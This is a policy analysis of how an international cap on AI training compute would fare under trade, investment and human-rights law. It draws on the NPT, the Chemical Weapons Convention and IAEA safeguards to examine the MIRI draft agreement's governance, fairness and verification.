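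Article 41 of the Vienna Convention on the Law of Treaties lets some of a treaty's parties change it among themselves if the treaty allows this, or if the treaty doesn't forbid the change and the change neither harms the other parties' rights nor defeats the treaty's purpose. A ban on chip sales to Brazil would harm Brazil's rights. In a 2015 case about Peruvian duties on farm imports, the WTO's Appellate Body said that members should use the WTO's own procedures, such as amendments and waivers, to change its rules. Two parties to a cap therefore couldn't be sure that a WTO panel would apply it even between them. They would do well to promise not to bring WTO claims against each other over measures the cap requires.

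Article 103 of the UN Charter gives duties under the Charter, including the duty to carry out Security Council decisions, priority over duties under any other agreement. In 1992 the Council ordered Libya to hand over two men accused of bombing an airliner over Lockerbie. Libya argued that a 1971 aviation treaty let it try them itself, but the International Court of Justice declined to protect it, because the Council's order appeared to prevail over the treaty. A training cap would get the same priority only if the Council ordered states to comply with it. Even then, some courts might resist. In 2008 the EU's highest court struck down a regulation that froze a Saudi businessman's assets on the Council's orders, because he had been given no chance to answer the accusations.

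### A refused sale

Suppose the United States has joined the cap and Brazil has not. A Brazilian company orders 5,000 AI chips from an American supplier. The US government refuses an export licence because Brazil is not a party, but it allows the same chips to be exported to Japan. Brazil takes the case to the WTO.

Brazil could easily show that US limits on chip exports to it breach the General Agreement on Tariffs and Trade (GATT), the WTO's main treaty on goods. Article I requires equal treatment, so if the United States gives an advantage to chips bound for Japan, it must give the same advantage to chips bound for Brazil. Article XI forbids export bans and quotas, with a few exceptions such as critical food shortages. The United States, the EU and Japan relied on Article XI when they won a case in 2014 against China's export quotas on rare earths, metals used in magnets and electronics.

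The United States would then need a defence, and the obvious one is Article XX, which permits measures "necessary to protect human, animal or plant life or health". A panel would weigh the importance of the aim, how much the refusal contributed to it and how much it restricted trade, then ask whether a milder measure would work as well.

No aim could be more important than preventing human extinction, so the argument would be about evidence. The case law on evidence is fairly favourable to governments. In a 2001 ruling on a French asbestos ban, the WTO Appellate Body held that a government may rely in good faith on a "divergent, but qualified and respected, opinion". *Confronting Catastrophic Risk* (Druzin, Boute and Ramsden, 2025) cites this ruling to show how governments could defend limits on AI. Warnings from scientists such as Bengio and Hinton would surely count as qualified and respected.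 But asbestos was a known carcinogen, and the dispute was about how dangerous particular uses were. A panel might want more evidence where experts disagree about whether the hazard exists at all.

Brazil's best reply would be that inspections would work as well as a refusal, and it could offer to let the agreement's inspectors watch the chips even though it had not joined. It could also point to the opening words of Article XX, which forbid arbitrary or unjustifiable discrimination between countries in the same position. The United States lost on this point in 1998, after it banned shrimp from countries that did not protect sea turtles as it required. The Appellate Body accepted the aim but objected that the United States had ignored other methods of protection and negotiated seriously with only some of the countries affected. The United States then made its rules more flexible and tried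 in good faith to negotiate a wider agreement, and the Appellate Body upheld the ban in 2001.

A cap's trade rules would therefore be easier to defend under trade law if any country could join on equal terms and if a non-party with equivalent controls could buy chips on the same terms as a party. The MIRI draft would let only parties obtain chips that could lead to superintelligence. It will need an exception in any case, because Taiwan has been a WTO member since 2002 but could not be a party.

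Some of the draft's other trade rules would be easier for a government to defend than others. Parties would need authorisation to sell non-parties any chip made to the 28-nanometre standard or finer, even one not meant for AI. That standard dates from about 2011, and the rule would cover processors in phones and many cars, so it would be hard to show that restricting them all was necessary. But non-parties could still rent monitored AI chips in the parties' data centres, so the United States could tell the panel that Brazil still had use of the hardware without owning it.

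### The security exception

The United States could also defend the refusal on national security grounds. Article XXI of the GATT allows a member to take action "which it considers necessary" to protect its essential security interests. The action must relate to nuclear materials or to arms and military supplies, or be taken in war or another "emergency in international relations". A separate paragraph covers action to carry out a member's UN Charter duties for peace and security.

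For decades governments disagreed about whether a panel could review a national-security claim. The United States and Saudi Arabia argued that each member was the only judge of its own security. The first ruling on the question came in April 2019, in *Russia – Traffic in Transit*. Herbert Smith Freehills' *Landmark ruling on the WTO national security exception* suggested that the two countries might have to revisit their position as a result. In that case, Russia had forced Ukrainian goods bound for Kazakhstan to detour through Belarus and had banned some of them from its territory altogether.

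Mayer Brown's *WTO Issues Ruling in Russia* (2019) explains that the panel held it could review Russia's claim. The panel would decide, as a matter of fact, whether an emergency existed. Russia could define its own security interests and choose its measures, as long as it acted in good faith and the measures could plausibly protect those interests. Russia met the test because its relations with Ukraine had collapsed after 2014. The case note *Russia—Measures Concerning Traffic in Transit* calls it unusual for a WTO panel to find no breach at all.

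In December 2022, by contrast, panels rejected security defences raised by the United States. It had put tariffs of 25 percent on steel and 10 percent on aluminium, partly because it considered a worldwide glut a threat to its security. Panels found that the glut was not an emergency in international relations. Another dispute concerned a rule that goods from Hong Kong must carry a "China" label, which the United States had imposed after China restricted freedoms in the territory. The panel accepted that relations were tense but found that an emergency required something close to a breakdown.

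On this reading, the exception would not cover the refusal to Brazil. Relations between Brazil and the United States would be nowhere near a breakdown, and a danger from AI to everyone is not obviously an emergency in relations between states. Drafters could call it one in the preamble, and the signatures of many governments would be some evidence that they meant it. But the panel would decide whether an emergency exists, and Brazil would not have signed. The heading on military supplies would help if the chips were going to the Brazilian army, but not if they were going to a bank.

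The paragraph on Charter duties would be a far better defence, provided the Security Council had acted first. If the Council had decided that all states must refuse AI chips to countries without inspections, the United States would be carrying out a Charter duty, and Article 103 would also give that duty priority. A resolution that only "calls upon" states to restrict sales, or praises the agreement without ordering anything, would probably not be enough.

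### What happens after a ruling

Brazil might win its case and still get no chips. The United States has blocked new appointments to the WTO's Appellate Body for years, and since December 2019 the body has had too few members to hear appeals. A government that loses before a panel can still appeal, and the ruling has no legal effect while the appeal is pending. The United States appealed the 2022 rulings in this way.

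Other members of the agreement would be more exposed. The EU, China, Japan, Brazil and others have agreed to use a substitute appeals procedure among themselves, so if the EU blocked sales of Dutch chipmaking machines to Brazil, Brazil could get a final ruling against it. Even then, the penalty might be bearable. After the EU lost a case over its ban on hormone-treated beef, the WTO authorised the United States in 1999 to impose retaliatory tariffs on $116.8 million of European goods a year, but the EU kept the ban.

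Governments already restrict chip sales without WTO approval. Since October 2022 the United States has required licences to sell advanced AI chips and chipmaking equipment to China, and it tightened the controls last month. Japan and the Netherlands introduced related controls on equipment in 2023. China filed a WTO complaint against the American rules in December 2022, but no panel has ruled on it. China cited national security when it began requiring export licences for several rare earths in 2025.

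The closest precedent for dividing countries into those that can buy AI chips and those that can't is a rule the Biden administration issued in January 2025. It let 18 allies buy chips almost freely, set quotas for most other countries, including Poland and Switzerland, and kept sales to China and other adversaries almost completely banned. The Trump administration dropped the rule that May, before companies had to comply. Some of the countries with quotas complained publicly, but none took the matter to the WTO.

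The economist Thomas Schelling remarked in 1971 that "trade policy is national security policy" (quoted in *Separating the Political from the Economic*, 2021). Governments now largely treat the chip trade this way, so trade law is unlikely to stop a cap. It could still make a cap harder to maintain, because a non-party with a good legal case can retaliate and present itself as the victim of a cartel, and the parties would want its cooperation on inspections.

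### How earlier treaties treated outsiders

The Montreal Protocol barred its parties from importing CFCs from non-parties from 1990, and from exporting CFCs to them from 1993. Parties could exempt a non-party that obeyed the same limits and supplied data to prove it, much like the flexibility the Appellate Body later required in the shrimp case. During the negotiations, a GATT secretariat official advised that the health exception could probably cover the bans, and no government ever challenged them. South Korea, whose electronics factories used CFCs as solvents, joined in 1992 partly to avoid the bans. Every UN member has now ratified the protocol.

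The CWC sorts chemicals by danger:

- **Schedule 1**, which includes nerve agents. Parties may transfer these only to other parties, in small amounts and for a few purposes such as medical research.
- **Schedule 2**, which includes thiodiglycol, an ingredient of both mustard gas and some inks. Since April 2000 parties may trade these only with other parties.
- **Schedule 3**, which includes phosgene, a First World War gas that the plastics industry uses in large quantities. Parties may sell these to non-parties that certify a peaceful use.

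Egypt and Israel are WTO members but not parties to the Chemical Weapons Convention (CWC), so the convention's ban on trading Schedule 2 chemicals with non-parties has applied to them for more than 25 years. Neither has challenged the ban at the WTO. The drafters of a cap on AI training could set similar tiers of trade restrictions. They could ban sales of AI chips and chipmaking machines to non-parties that are not inspected, and require only a simple certificate for ordinary phone and car chips.

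These precedents are encouraging but inconclusive, because no WTO panel has tested either treaty's trade bans. The markets for CFCs and mustard-gas ingredients were also small. AI chip sales are worth hundreds of billions of dollars a year, and a country without the chips may fall behind economically, so non-parties would have far more reason to sue.

Governments could remove most of the doubt in advance. The WTO can waive its rules by a three-quarters majority, although in practice it looks for consensus. In 2003 it granted a waiver for the Kimberley Process, whose members trade rough diamonds only with each other to keep rebel armies from selling them. A waiver for AI chips would be harder to get, since any WTO member outside the AI treaty that wanted chips could block consensus. Governments could also state in their trade agreements that the cap takes priority. The North American Free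 Trade Agreement of 1992 did this for the trade rules of the Montreal Protocol and two other environmental treaties.

### Data-centre owners

Only governments can bring WTO cases, but more than 2,000 investment treaties let foreign companies sue a government before arbitrators. China has more than 100 such treaties and the United States about 40, though they have none with each other. An American company whose data centre in China had to shut down would therefore have no treaty claim unless it had invested through another country.

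A data-centre owner would probably argue that the cap had expropriated its property. Investment treaties allow expropriation only for a public purpose, and they require compensation however good that purpose is. Costa Rica took land from American investors in 1978 for a nature reserve, and in 2000 a tribunal ordered it to pay $16 million. If a party to a cap seized foreign-owned chips, it should expect to be ordered to pay compensation too.

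The owner would have a weaker claim if the government only regulated how the chips were used. The Canadian company Methanex sought nearly $1 billion from the United States after California banned a petrol additive made from its product, and lost in 2005. Philip Morris lost to Uruguay in 2016 over large health warnings on cigarette packets. Both tribunals accepted that a government owes nothing to those who lose money when it regulates for public health in good faith and without discrimination. Most data-centre owners would probably lose too because they could keep running existing models, which is also why they would probably lose under American law.

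The draft's shutdown rule would be harder to defend. If inspectors could not verify what a chip cluster was doing, its owner would have to power it down until they could. Scher and colleagues note that AI chips usually last only a few years, and think it may take two to five years to develop secure monitoring built into chips. A shutdown of that length would destroy most of the chips' value, even though the owner kept them. Tribunals look at how much value an investor has lost and for how long, so the owner might well win a claim.

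The Methanex tribunal also made an exception for governments that had given an investor specific assurances. Many governments now compete for data centres with promises about electricity, taxes and permits. A promise not to interfere with a site's operation could be expensive to break, so officials who think a cap is possible should avoid making such a promise.

Germany's exit from nuclear power suggests how much investors' claims against limits on AI training could cost governments. After the Fukushima accident in 2011, Germany ordered its reactors to close by 2022, and the Swedish company Vattenfall claimed more than €4 billion under the Energy Charter Treaty. The case ended in 2021, when Germany agreed to pay four power companies €2.4 billion, of which Vattenfall received €1.4 billion. The arbitrators never decided whether Germany had broken the treaty.

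Some treaties also have a security exception, but tribunals may apply it to only part of a measure. After India cancelled a satellite contract in 2011, a tribunal applied the exception to the 60 percent of the radio spectrum that India wanted for military and similar uses. It treated the other 40 percent as expropriated. If a government shut down a commercial data centre along with military ones, a tribunal could likewise decide that the exception covers only the military ones.

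The parties could agree in the treaty setting the cap that measures it requires do not breach their investment treaties with each other. Under Article 30 of the Vienna Convention on the Law of Treaties, that would settle the matter between them, but investors from non-parties would keep their rights. Some companies would then try to transfer ownership of their data centres to holding companies in non-parties. Philip Morris similarly put its Australian business under a Hong Kong company before suing Australia over its plain-packaging law for cigarettes. The tribunal dismissed the case in 2015 as an abuse of rights because the company had foreseen the dispute when it restructured.

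### Freedom to research and publish

The draft's ban on funding, teaching or publishing prohibited research raises a different problem because it takes a right away from citizens. Two UN human-rights treaties of 1966 apply. Article 15 of the economic and social rights covenant gives everyone the right to enjoy the benefits of scientific progress, and commits states to respect "the freedom indispensable for scientific research". Article 19 of the civil and political rights covenant protects the freedom to seek, receive and share information across borders. China has ratified only the first covenant and the United States only the second.

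A state may restrict the rights in the first covenant by law if the restriction is compatible with their nature and serves only the general welfare in a democratic society. Under the second covenant, a restriction must have a basis in law and be necessary for an aim such as national security or public health. A narrow ban on publishing instructions for secretly training dangerous models could probably meet these conditions. A ban on teaching how to train general AI models more efficiently would be much harder to justify, since universities now teach this to undergraduates.

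The wording of the MIRI draft makes the problem worse. A restriction must be clear enough for people to know what it forbids, yet in an emergency the head of the agreement's technical body could immediately redraw the boundary of restricted research. The change would last thirty days without approval from the United States and China. A scientist could lawfully post a paper in the morning and learn that evening that its subject was now forbidden. Human-rights law does not let a state punish the scientist for that paper. Under the draft, researchers could ask where the boundary lies but could not appeal to a court or independent panel. National laws would have to provide a way to appeal and should start penalties only after public notice.

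In 2011 the Dutch virologist Ron Fouchier altered a deadly bird-flu virus so that it spread through the air between ferrets. The Dutch government decided that sending the paper to the American journal *Science* was an export of sensitive technology and required a licence. Fouchier applied under protest and received one, and the paper appeared in June 2012. A Dutch court upheld the licence requirement in 2013, but an appeal court set that judgment aside in 2015 without settling whether a licence was required. The case modestly supports reviewing particular papers before publication, but not banning a whole subject.

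The right to benefit from science is also a reason to keep the draft's exemptions for medicine and other specific uses. In 2020 the UN committee that monitors the economic and social rights covenant endorsed caution where research might cause unacceptable harm, but warned against letting it block beneficial science. A patient who might have been helped by a banned model has an interest under Article 15 of the covenant, although it would be hard to prove what the model would have done.

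### Does the law already require states to act?

Druzin and his co-authors, three law professors in Hong Kong, argue that existing human-rights law already obliges states to regulate AI because it might cause human extinction.

Druzin and colleagues start from the precautionary principle, which governments adopted in the Rio Declaration of 1992. Under this principle, where there are threats of serious or irreversible damage, a lack of full scientific certainty is no reason to postpone cost-effective measures against environmental harm. They argue that the principle has since spread to public health and dangerous technology and has become a general principle of international law. Extinction is irreversible, and expert disagreement about AI is the kind of uncertainty the principle addresses.

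Druzin and colleagues conclude that the right to life requires governments to assess the risk from AI, license and supervise developers, and punish those who endanger life. Under this right, a state must protect people from foreseeable threats as well as refrain from killing them arbitrarily. The UN Human Rights Committee, which monitors the International Covenant on Civil and Political Rights, considers that the duty to protect can arise even if nobody has died and the danger is not imminent. The European Court of Human Rights has applied a similar duty to rubbish tips, reservoirs and mudslides, so the threat need not come from a human attacker. The duty can also cover harm abroad caused by activities at home.

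Opponents say that limiting AI training gives up large, certain benefits to avoid a speculative danger. Druzin and colleagues reply that even Cass Sunstein, a legal scholar and critic of the precautionary principle, accepts a wide margin of safety against catastrophes whose probability nobody can estimate. That is a reasonable answer to the policy objection, but it does not show that the law imposes the duty.

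International tribunals have been much more cautious about the principle:

- In 1998 the WTO's Appellate Body found that, outside environmental law at least, it "still awaits authoritative formulation".
- A WTO panel on genetically modified crops noted in 2006 that no international court had yet recognised it as general or customary law.
- In 2010 the International Court accepted that precaution might help to interpret a treaty between Argentina and Uruguay, but refused to make Uruguay prove that its pulp mills were safe.

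The third ruling complicates proposals, such as Miotti's draft, that would require AI developers to prove their models safe. Druzin and colleagues find this requirement logical but admit that it lacks enough international support.

The International Court's 2025 climate opinion helps their case more. The Court described precaution as a guide to the care that states must take to prevent serious environmental harm, and agreed with an earlier ruling that a state fails to take that care if it ignores "plausible indications of potential risks". It judged risk by probability and severity together, so even a small chance of extinction could require states to do a great deal. It also found that states must make good-faith efforts at collective action, although they need not conclude treaties.

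But all of this concerned the environment. The Court demanded strict care over greenhouse gases because the scientific evidence of danger was beyond dispute, and there is no comparable consensus about the dangers of AI. One could argue that an AI that killed everyone would also destroy the human environment, but a court would have to be bold to extend environmental law that far.

The right-to-life cases are also weaker than they first appear. Druzin and colleagues cite a complaint by Torres Strait Islanders against Australia, in which the Human Rights Committee considered the danger from rising seas 10 to 15 years ahead. In 2022 the Committee found that Australia had violated the islanders' rights to their homes and culture, but not their right to life, partly because Australia still had time to protect them. A government could make the same argument about superintelligence, although those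 who expect it within a few years would disagree. The European rulings on rubbish tips and mudslides involved known local hazards that had already killed people.

Even if a court accepted the duty, it would probably leave the choice of measures to governments. A state could say it was meeting the duty with safety tests, incident reports and research funding. Druzin and colleagues do not specify what regulation the duty requires, and their argument does not lead to a particular number of FLOP. They also concede that precaution does not release states from their trade and investment treaties. It can only help states justify restrictions under the exceptions already in those treaties.

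Campaigners would have their best chance in Europe, where individuals can take governments to a human-rights court whose judgments are binding. In 2024 that court ruled against Switzerland for inadequate climate laws but let the Swiss decide how to improve them. A similar case about AI might, at best, force a European government to assess the danger and license developers. No international human-rights court can hear such a case against the United States or China.

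## Unequal rights and shared benefits: the bargain in the NPT

Existing law doesn't clearly oblige governments to limit AI training, so a cap would need terms they would accept. The most detailed draft agreement, from MIRI, gives the United States and China far more say than any other country. The NPT is the most successful precedent for unequal terms. Five of its roughly 190 members keep nuclear weapons, and the rest have promised never to own them.

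### What each side promised

Article IX defines a nuclear-weapon state as one that exploded a nuclear device before 1 January 1967. The United States, the Soviet Union, Britain, France and China had done so. Any other country can join only as a state without nuclear weapons, whatever it has built since. The main duties and rights are these:

- **Article I.** The five may not give nuclear weapons to anyone or help other states make them.
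- **Article II.** The other parties may not make or acquire them.
- **Article III.** The other parties accept IAEA safeguards on all their nuclear material. The five need not, although each has volunteered some civilian sites for inspection.
- **Article IV.** Every party keeps an "inalienable right" to peaceful nuclear energy, and those with the technology should help the rest, especially developing countries.
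- **Article VI.** All parties promise to negotiate in good faith on ending the arms race and on nuclear disarmament. In practice this duty falls on the five.

The states without nuclear weapons accepted the treaty in return for Articles IV and VI. They also gained some assurance that their neighbours would not get the bomb. In 1963 President Kennedy feared that 15 to 25 countries might have nuclear weapons by the 1970s, and today nine do. The treaty is part of the reason there are so few, along with American security guarantees and the cost of building a bomb.

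Article VI sets no deadline or numerical targets. The International Court of Justice advised in 1996 that the article requires states to conclude disarmament negotiations as well as hold them. The Marshall Islands later sued Britain, India and Pakistan over disarmament, but the Court dismissed the cases in 2016 without ruling on the merits. The world's nuclear stockpile has fallen from about 70,000 warheads in 1986 to about 12,000, mostly through decisions by the United States and the Soviet Union, later Russia. New START, the last treaty limiting the American and Russian arsenals, expired in February 2026, and China is enlarging its own arsenal.

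### India's charge

India took part in the negotiations but refused to sign. It wanted the nuclear powers to stop building weapons at the same time as everyone else renounced them, and it called the treaty discriminatory because only the states without weapons accepted firm limits. In 1998, after India's second round of tests, the Indian politician Jaswant Singh called the system "nuclear apartheid". India also had a security motive. It had lost a war to China in 1962, and China first tested a weapon in 1964, early enough for the treaty to recognise China as a nuclear power. India's first test came in 1974.

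An exemption for India weakened the bargain further. In 1992, the main exporters of nuclear technology had agreed to sell only to countries that put all their nuclear activity under safeguards. In 2008, at the United States' urging, they exempted India, which could then buy reactors and fuel while keeping its weapons. A large country that stayed out of a training cap might reasonably expect a similar exemption if it waited long enough.

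### From a trial period to a permanent treaty

The United States and the Soviet Union wanted the NPT to last indefinitely, but Italy and others objected. The negotiators settled on 25 years, after which a conference would decide whether to extend it. That decision gave the states without nuclear weapons one strong bargaining position, which they used when the conference met in New York in 1995. Some of them, including Indonesia, preferred a series of fixed renewals. The conference made the treaty permanent without a vote, as part of a package that included commitments to a complete test ban by 1996, stronger reviews, and work toward a Middle East free of nuclear, chemical and biological weapons.

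The test ban is still not in force, and the Middle Eastern zone does not exist. The other states can still complain at the review conferences every five years, but they can no longer threaten to let the treaty lapse. The MIRI draft would also last indefinitely, with no trial period. Countries that distrust the two leading powers would do better with a fixed term and a vote on renewal, but the cap could then lapse at the end of each term.

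The 2026 Review Conference also failed. After four weeks of talks in New York, its president, Do Hung Viet of Vietnam, announced on 22 May that the parties could not agree on an eight-page final document. The Arms Control Association's *2026 NPT Review Conference Stymied by Disputes* (2026) reports that the main obstacle was a sentence declaring that Iran could never seek nuclear weapons. The United States insisted on the sentence, but Iran rejected it and objected that the text no longer condemned the American and Israeli attacks on its safeguarded nuclear sites.

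This was the third failure in a row. The 2015 conference broke down over the Middle Eastern zone and the 2022 conference over Russia's occupation of a Ukrainian nuclear plant. Goodman (2026), in *The 11th NPT Review Conference ends with a whimper*, concludes that these meetings should not focus on regional disputes. Avoiding those disputes might produce more final documents, but it would not settle the wider argument. In November, Khotcholava (2026), in *The fault lines that persist six months on*, still found the parties divided over disarmament, non-proliferation and peaceful uses. No government left the treaty over the failure, so an unequal treaty can evidently survive a long quarrel about fairness. But its parties have much more trouble agreeing on anything new, which would be a problem for a training cap because it would need frequent changes.

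### The Baruch Plan

The United States had earlier proposed a more equal system. In June 1946, when the United States was the only country with atomic bombs, the financier Bernard Baruch presented its plan to a new UN commission. An international authority would own or manage all dangerous nuclear activity, starting with the uranium mines, and would license and inspect the rest. Violators would face swift punishment, which no permanent member of the Security Council could veto. Once the controls were working, the United States would stop making bombs and give up the ones it had.

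The Soviet Union answered five days later with a proposal that reversed the order. States would first ban the bomb and destroy existing stocks, then discuss controls, and the veto would stay. At the end of 1946 the commission endorsed the American approach by ten votes to none, with the Soviet Union and Poland abstaining. The American plan then stalled in the Security Council, and in August 1949 the Soviet Union tested its own bomb.

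The plan's timetable was a large part of the problem. Soviet territory would have been open to inspectors while the United States still had its bombs, and American scientists would have kept their knowledge even after the bombs were given up. Countries friendly to the United States also held most of the votes in the UN, so without a veto Soviet leaders expected to lose every dispute. Better terms would probably not have worked, because Stalin had already ordered a crash programme to build a bomb. American politics were not much more promising, since in August 1946 Congress barred the government from sharing nuclear secrets even with Britain, its wartime partner.

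The MIRI draft has a better timetable than Baruch's plan. All parties would have the same 120 days to register their large chip clusters and move them to monitored sites, so neither power would have to disarm first. The draft takes the opposite approach to the veto.

### Two members, two vetoes

In the draft by Scher and colleagues, the Executive Council has two members, the United States and China. It sets policy, appoints the head of the technical body and can amend the agreement for all parties. It acts by consensus, so each member has a veto. The two can admit other countries to the council or invite them to join discussions, but no other country has a right to a seat. Other parties may suggest amendments and attend a review conference every three years, but the council may ignore what they say there.

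The two powers would also control other countries' research directly. A French laboratory that wanted to train a model with more than 10²² FLOP would need written approval from American and Chinese inspectors at the site, and either could refuse. Both governments would receive everything the technical body learned about the project.

The drafters' reasons are mostly practical. A small council can act quickly, and they think voting power should reflect actual power over AI. Negotiations would decide whether countries with their own leverage get seats. Only council members would fund the regular budget, which would spare poorer countries the cost.

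Scher and colleagues compare their council to the IAEA's Board of Governors, but that board is far more inclusive, with 35 members and no vetoes. Each outgoing board designates about a dozen countries advanced in nuclear technology, either worldwide or within their region, and the IAEA's full membership elects the rest. India regularly holds a designated seat although it never joined the NPT. An AI board chosen this way would probably include the Netherlands, Japan and South Korea, which make essential chips or equipment, along with elected members from Africa and Latin America. It would act more slowly than a council of two, but it could leave urgent changes to a smaller committee.

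The vetoes would also seriously weaken challenge inspections, which need the council's unanimous approval. The draft doesn't require an accused member to stand aside, so the United States could block the search of a suspected secret data centre in Nevada, and China could do the same at home. Each would still have its own intelligence services and its inspectors at declared sites, but challenge inspections exist mainly for sites that nobody has declared. Under the CWC's better rule, an inspection goes ahead unless three-quarters of that treaty's 41-member council vote to stop it, and neither the accuser nor the accused may vote. The United States and China could accept a similar rule for inspections and keep their vetoes over changes to the rules.

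### Would a cap freeze the current lead?

The ban itself is fairer than the NPT's, because the United States and China could not train models above 10²⁴ FLOP either. The inequality would come from existing models, which would stay in use after the agreement took effect. Most of the largest ones belong to companies in those two countries.

The drafters counted 50 to 100 models above the cap in mid-2025, and the number has certainly grown since. A list from Epoch AI that ends around the same time has 33 models trained with at least 10²⁵ FLOP, ten times the cap. American developers made 26 of them, Chinese developers four, French developers two and a Saudi developer one. Epoch AI's *How many AI models will exceed compute thresholds?* (2025) projected about 30 notable models above 10²⁶ FLOP by the start of 2027, with a plausible range of 10 to 80. If that is roughly right, an agreement that took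 effect next year would leave in use dozens of models trained with at least a hundred times the computation allowed for any new model. Waiting would widen the gap. GovAI's *Trends in Frontier AI Model Count* forecasts between 103 and 306 models above 10²⁵ FLOP by the end of 2028.

At present, a lead in AI lasts only months before competitors train something comparable. A cap on training would stop them from catching up that way, and Scher and colleagues think the halt might have to last for decades. The council could also limit chip production to replacements and modest expansion, so a country that joined with few chips might never get many more.

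This would matter to governments that want "sovereign" AI, meaning models under their own control. *The Feasibility of Training Sovereign Language Models in the Global South* (2025), a study of Brazil and Mexico, assumes that a strategically useful national model takes at least 3 × 10²⁴ FLOP to train, three times the cap. Adapting an existing model takes less compute, but the draft limits this further training to 10²³ FLOP. *Thomson* (2026) describes two models adapted for sovereign use. Across all stages, the larger took about 4.6 × 10²³ FLOP and the smaller 1.6 × 10²³. Both totals exceed the limit, though the developers might have complied by splitting the work into separate runs.

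The freeze would still be less complete than the nuclear one because some existing models, unlike warheads, can be copied. Anyone can download Llama 3.1-405B, an American model on Epoch AI's list. The drafters leave existing models alone partly because nobody can recall the ones already published. That reason doesn't apply to models that companies keep on their own servers, which governments could order them to delete. But deletion would destroy valuable services, and the United States would probably refuse to sign a treaty that required it. A more realistic counterpart to Article VI would be a duty to offer other parties access to those models on fair terms, starting by a set date.

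### What other countries could ask for

Countries that expect superintelligence to kill everyone would have good reason to accept second-class membership, much as many states accepted the NPT because they feared a nuclear neighbour. Others would want something in return, and MIRI proposes offering access to the coalition's computing clusters for socially beneficial uses, technical assistance, and help with costs for poorer countries. Countries outside the coalition would be denied AI chips, and members would ban imports of their AI services.

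Of the eight proposals compared in *How to Catch a GPU* (Koopmanschap and Barten, 2026), only three include export controls to deny AI chips to outsiders. Only the proposal by Scher and colleagues raises the possibility of stopping outsiders from renting chips in the parties' data centres.

Nuclear history gives developing countries reason to distrust promises of access. In 1963 the United States agreed to supply fuel for India's Tarapur reactors for decades, but it stopped after India's 1974 test and a 1978 American law that required wider safeguards. France took over the supply in 1982. The IAEA now keeps a reserve of reactor fuel in Kazakhstan for countries that lose their supplier, but this has not persuaded Iran to give up enrichment. A supplier could cut off rented computing time in seconds, and a country couldn't protect itself by stockpiling years' worth, as it can with fuel.

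Chips on a country's own territory would be a better guarantee. The MIRI draft would allow chip sales between parties by default, so Brazil could join, buy chips and run existing models on them at home under inspection. The draft's preamble mentions access to the benefits of AI, but no article makes that access a right comparable to the one in Article IV of the NPT. Developing countries could ask for such a right, and for an independent panel to decide whether a party had lost it.

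Belfield (2025), in *Domestic frontier AI regulation, an IAEA for AI, an NPT for AI*, proposes a more open membership rule. Any country whose AI regulation passed international certification could import advanced chips, and the agency that certified it would also promote research and share benefits. Belfield thinks chip suppliers have more leverage than nuclear suppliers. Each item on the nuclear exporters' control list has between 6 and 59 manufacturers, while many steps in making AI chips have only one to three.

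Belfield would leave the largest training runs to a joint project of the United States, its allies and private companies, and argues that this would be safer and more legitimate than leaving them to one country or company. Agreements with adversaries would come last. China would then be in much the same position as the Soviet Union in 1946, asked to accept limits while a rival kept the most powerful technology. A project that included China would avoid this. Scher and colleagues mention a globally monitored project as one possible condition for lifting the restrictions they propose, so other countries could demand a share in that project before joining the agreement.

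### Taiwan

Scher and colleagues estimate that the Taiwanese company TSMC makes around 90 percent of the most advanced processor chips. Koopmanschap and Barten write that TSMC also dominates the packaging that joins AI processors to their memory. No agreement could track new chips reliably without Taiwan's cooperation, but China would not accept Taiwan as a party.

The drafters suggest copying Taiwan's nuclear arrangement. The government in Taipei ratified the NPT in 1970, while it still held China's seat at the UN. It lost that seat in October 1971 and its IAEA membership in December. An agreement that month between Taipei, the United States and the IAEA kept the agency's nuclear inspections going. Beijing has never accepted the agreement's legal basis but has let the inspections continue. Taiwan still says it is bound by the NPT.

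Inspections alone did not keep Taiwan from working on a bomb. In January 1988 Chang Hsien-yi, a senior nuclear official who was secretly informing the CIA, fled to the United States with evidence of a weapons programme. Taiwan depended on the United States for nuclear fuel and defence, so Washington was then able to make it shut down its largest research reactor.

American influence over TSMC is also strong, since the company relies on American customers, software and equipment. The larger difference is that China, which joined the IAEA only in 1984 and has no veto there, would have one on the AI council. The MIRI draft requires the council's unanimous approval for sales of chipmaking machines to a party, and sales to a non-party are presumed forbidden. China could therefore stop TSMC from receiving new Dutch machines no matter how the agreement classified Taiwan. Taiwan would also fear espionage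 if Chinese inspectors worked in its factories, and might see their presence as a concession on sovereignty.

The nuclear arrangement would therefore need changes to work for chips. The technical body could supply inspectors who are not Chinese or American nationals, and the agreement could approve equipment for monitored factories in advance, so that no single member could block a delivery. A better model for Taiwan's status is the 2000 convention on tuna and similar fish in the western and central Pacific, which lets Taiwan accept its rules as a "fishing entity", sit on the commission as Chinese Taipei and take part in decisions. China belongs to the same commission. Beijing would find a similar seat for Taiwan much harder to accept in an agreement about superintelligence, but it would also want the chips tracked.

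## Checking compliance: what nuclear verification offers

A government that gives up its own largest training runs will want to know that its rivals have given up theirs. Nuclear verification offers two main models for checking this. The IAEA inspects civilian nuclear activity in states that have promised not to build weapons, and Washington and Moscow inspected each other's missiles for most of the years from 1988 to 2020. The MIRI draft borrows from both, and takes its inspections of suspected sites from the CWC.

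### How the IAEA checks a state

A state without nuclear weapons that joins the NPT agrees to put all its nuclear material under safeguards. The checking then has four steps:

1. The state declares its nuclear material and describes the design of every plant that handles it. It must report a new plant as soon as it decides to build one.
2. Plant operators keep accounts of the material, much as a bank does with money, and the state reports the figures to the Agency.
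3. Inspectors put seals on containers and cameras in storage rooms, so that a count made in March still holds in June. The Agency has more than 1,400 cameras and 23,000 seals in place.
4. Inspectors visit to count items, weigh and sample material, and compare the results with the accounts. In 2024 the IAEA carried out more than 3,000 such checks at over 1,300 sites.

The accounts rest on one sum:

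material unaccounted for = opening stock + receipts − shipments − closing stock

The gap between recorded and measured material is rarely zero, because no plant measures its material perfectly. Inspectors have to judge whether measurement error can explain the gap. This accounting works well for fuel rods, which they can count, and less well for liquids and powders. Japan designed its Rokkasho plant to separate about eight tonnes of plutonium a year, so a 1 percent error would amount to about 80 kilograms a year.

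### How much is too much, and how soon

Inspectors can't track every gram, so the IAEA plans its work around a "significant quantity", roughly the amount of material that might be enough to make a bomb. This is 8 kilograms for plutonium and, for highly enriched uranium (20 percent uranium-235 or more), 25 kilograms of uranium-235. These figures allow for losses in manufacturing. A 1 percent error at Rokkasho would equal ten significant quantities.

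The Agency also sets timeliness goals for how quickly it should detect a loss. These roughly follow the time a state would need to turn the material into metal bomb parts if it had already built and tested everything else.

| Material | Significant quantity | Time to make bomb parts | Basic timeliness goal |
|---|---|---|---|
| Plutonium or highly enriched uranium, as metal | 8 kg plutonium or 25 kg uranium-235 | 7–10 days | 1 month |
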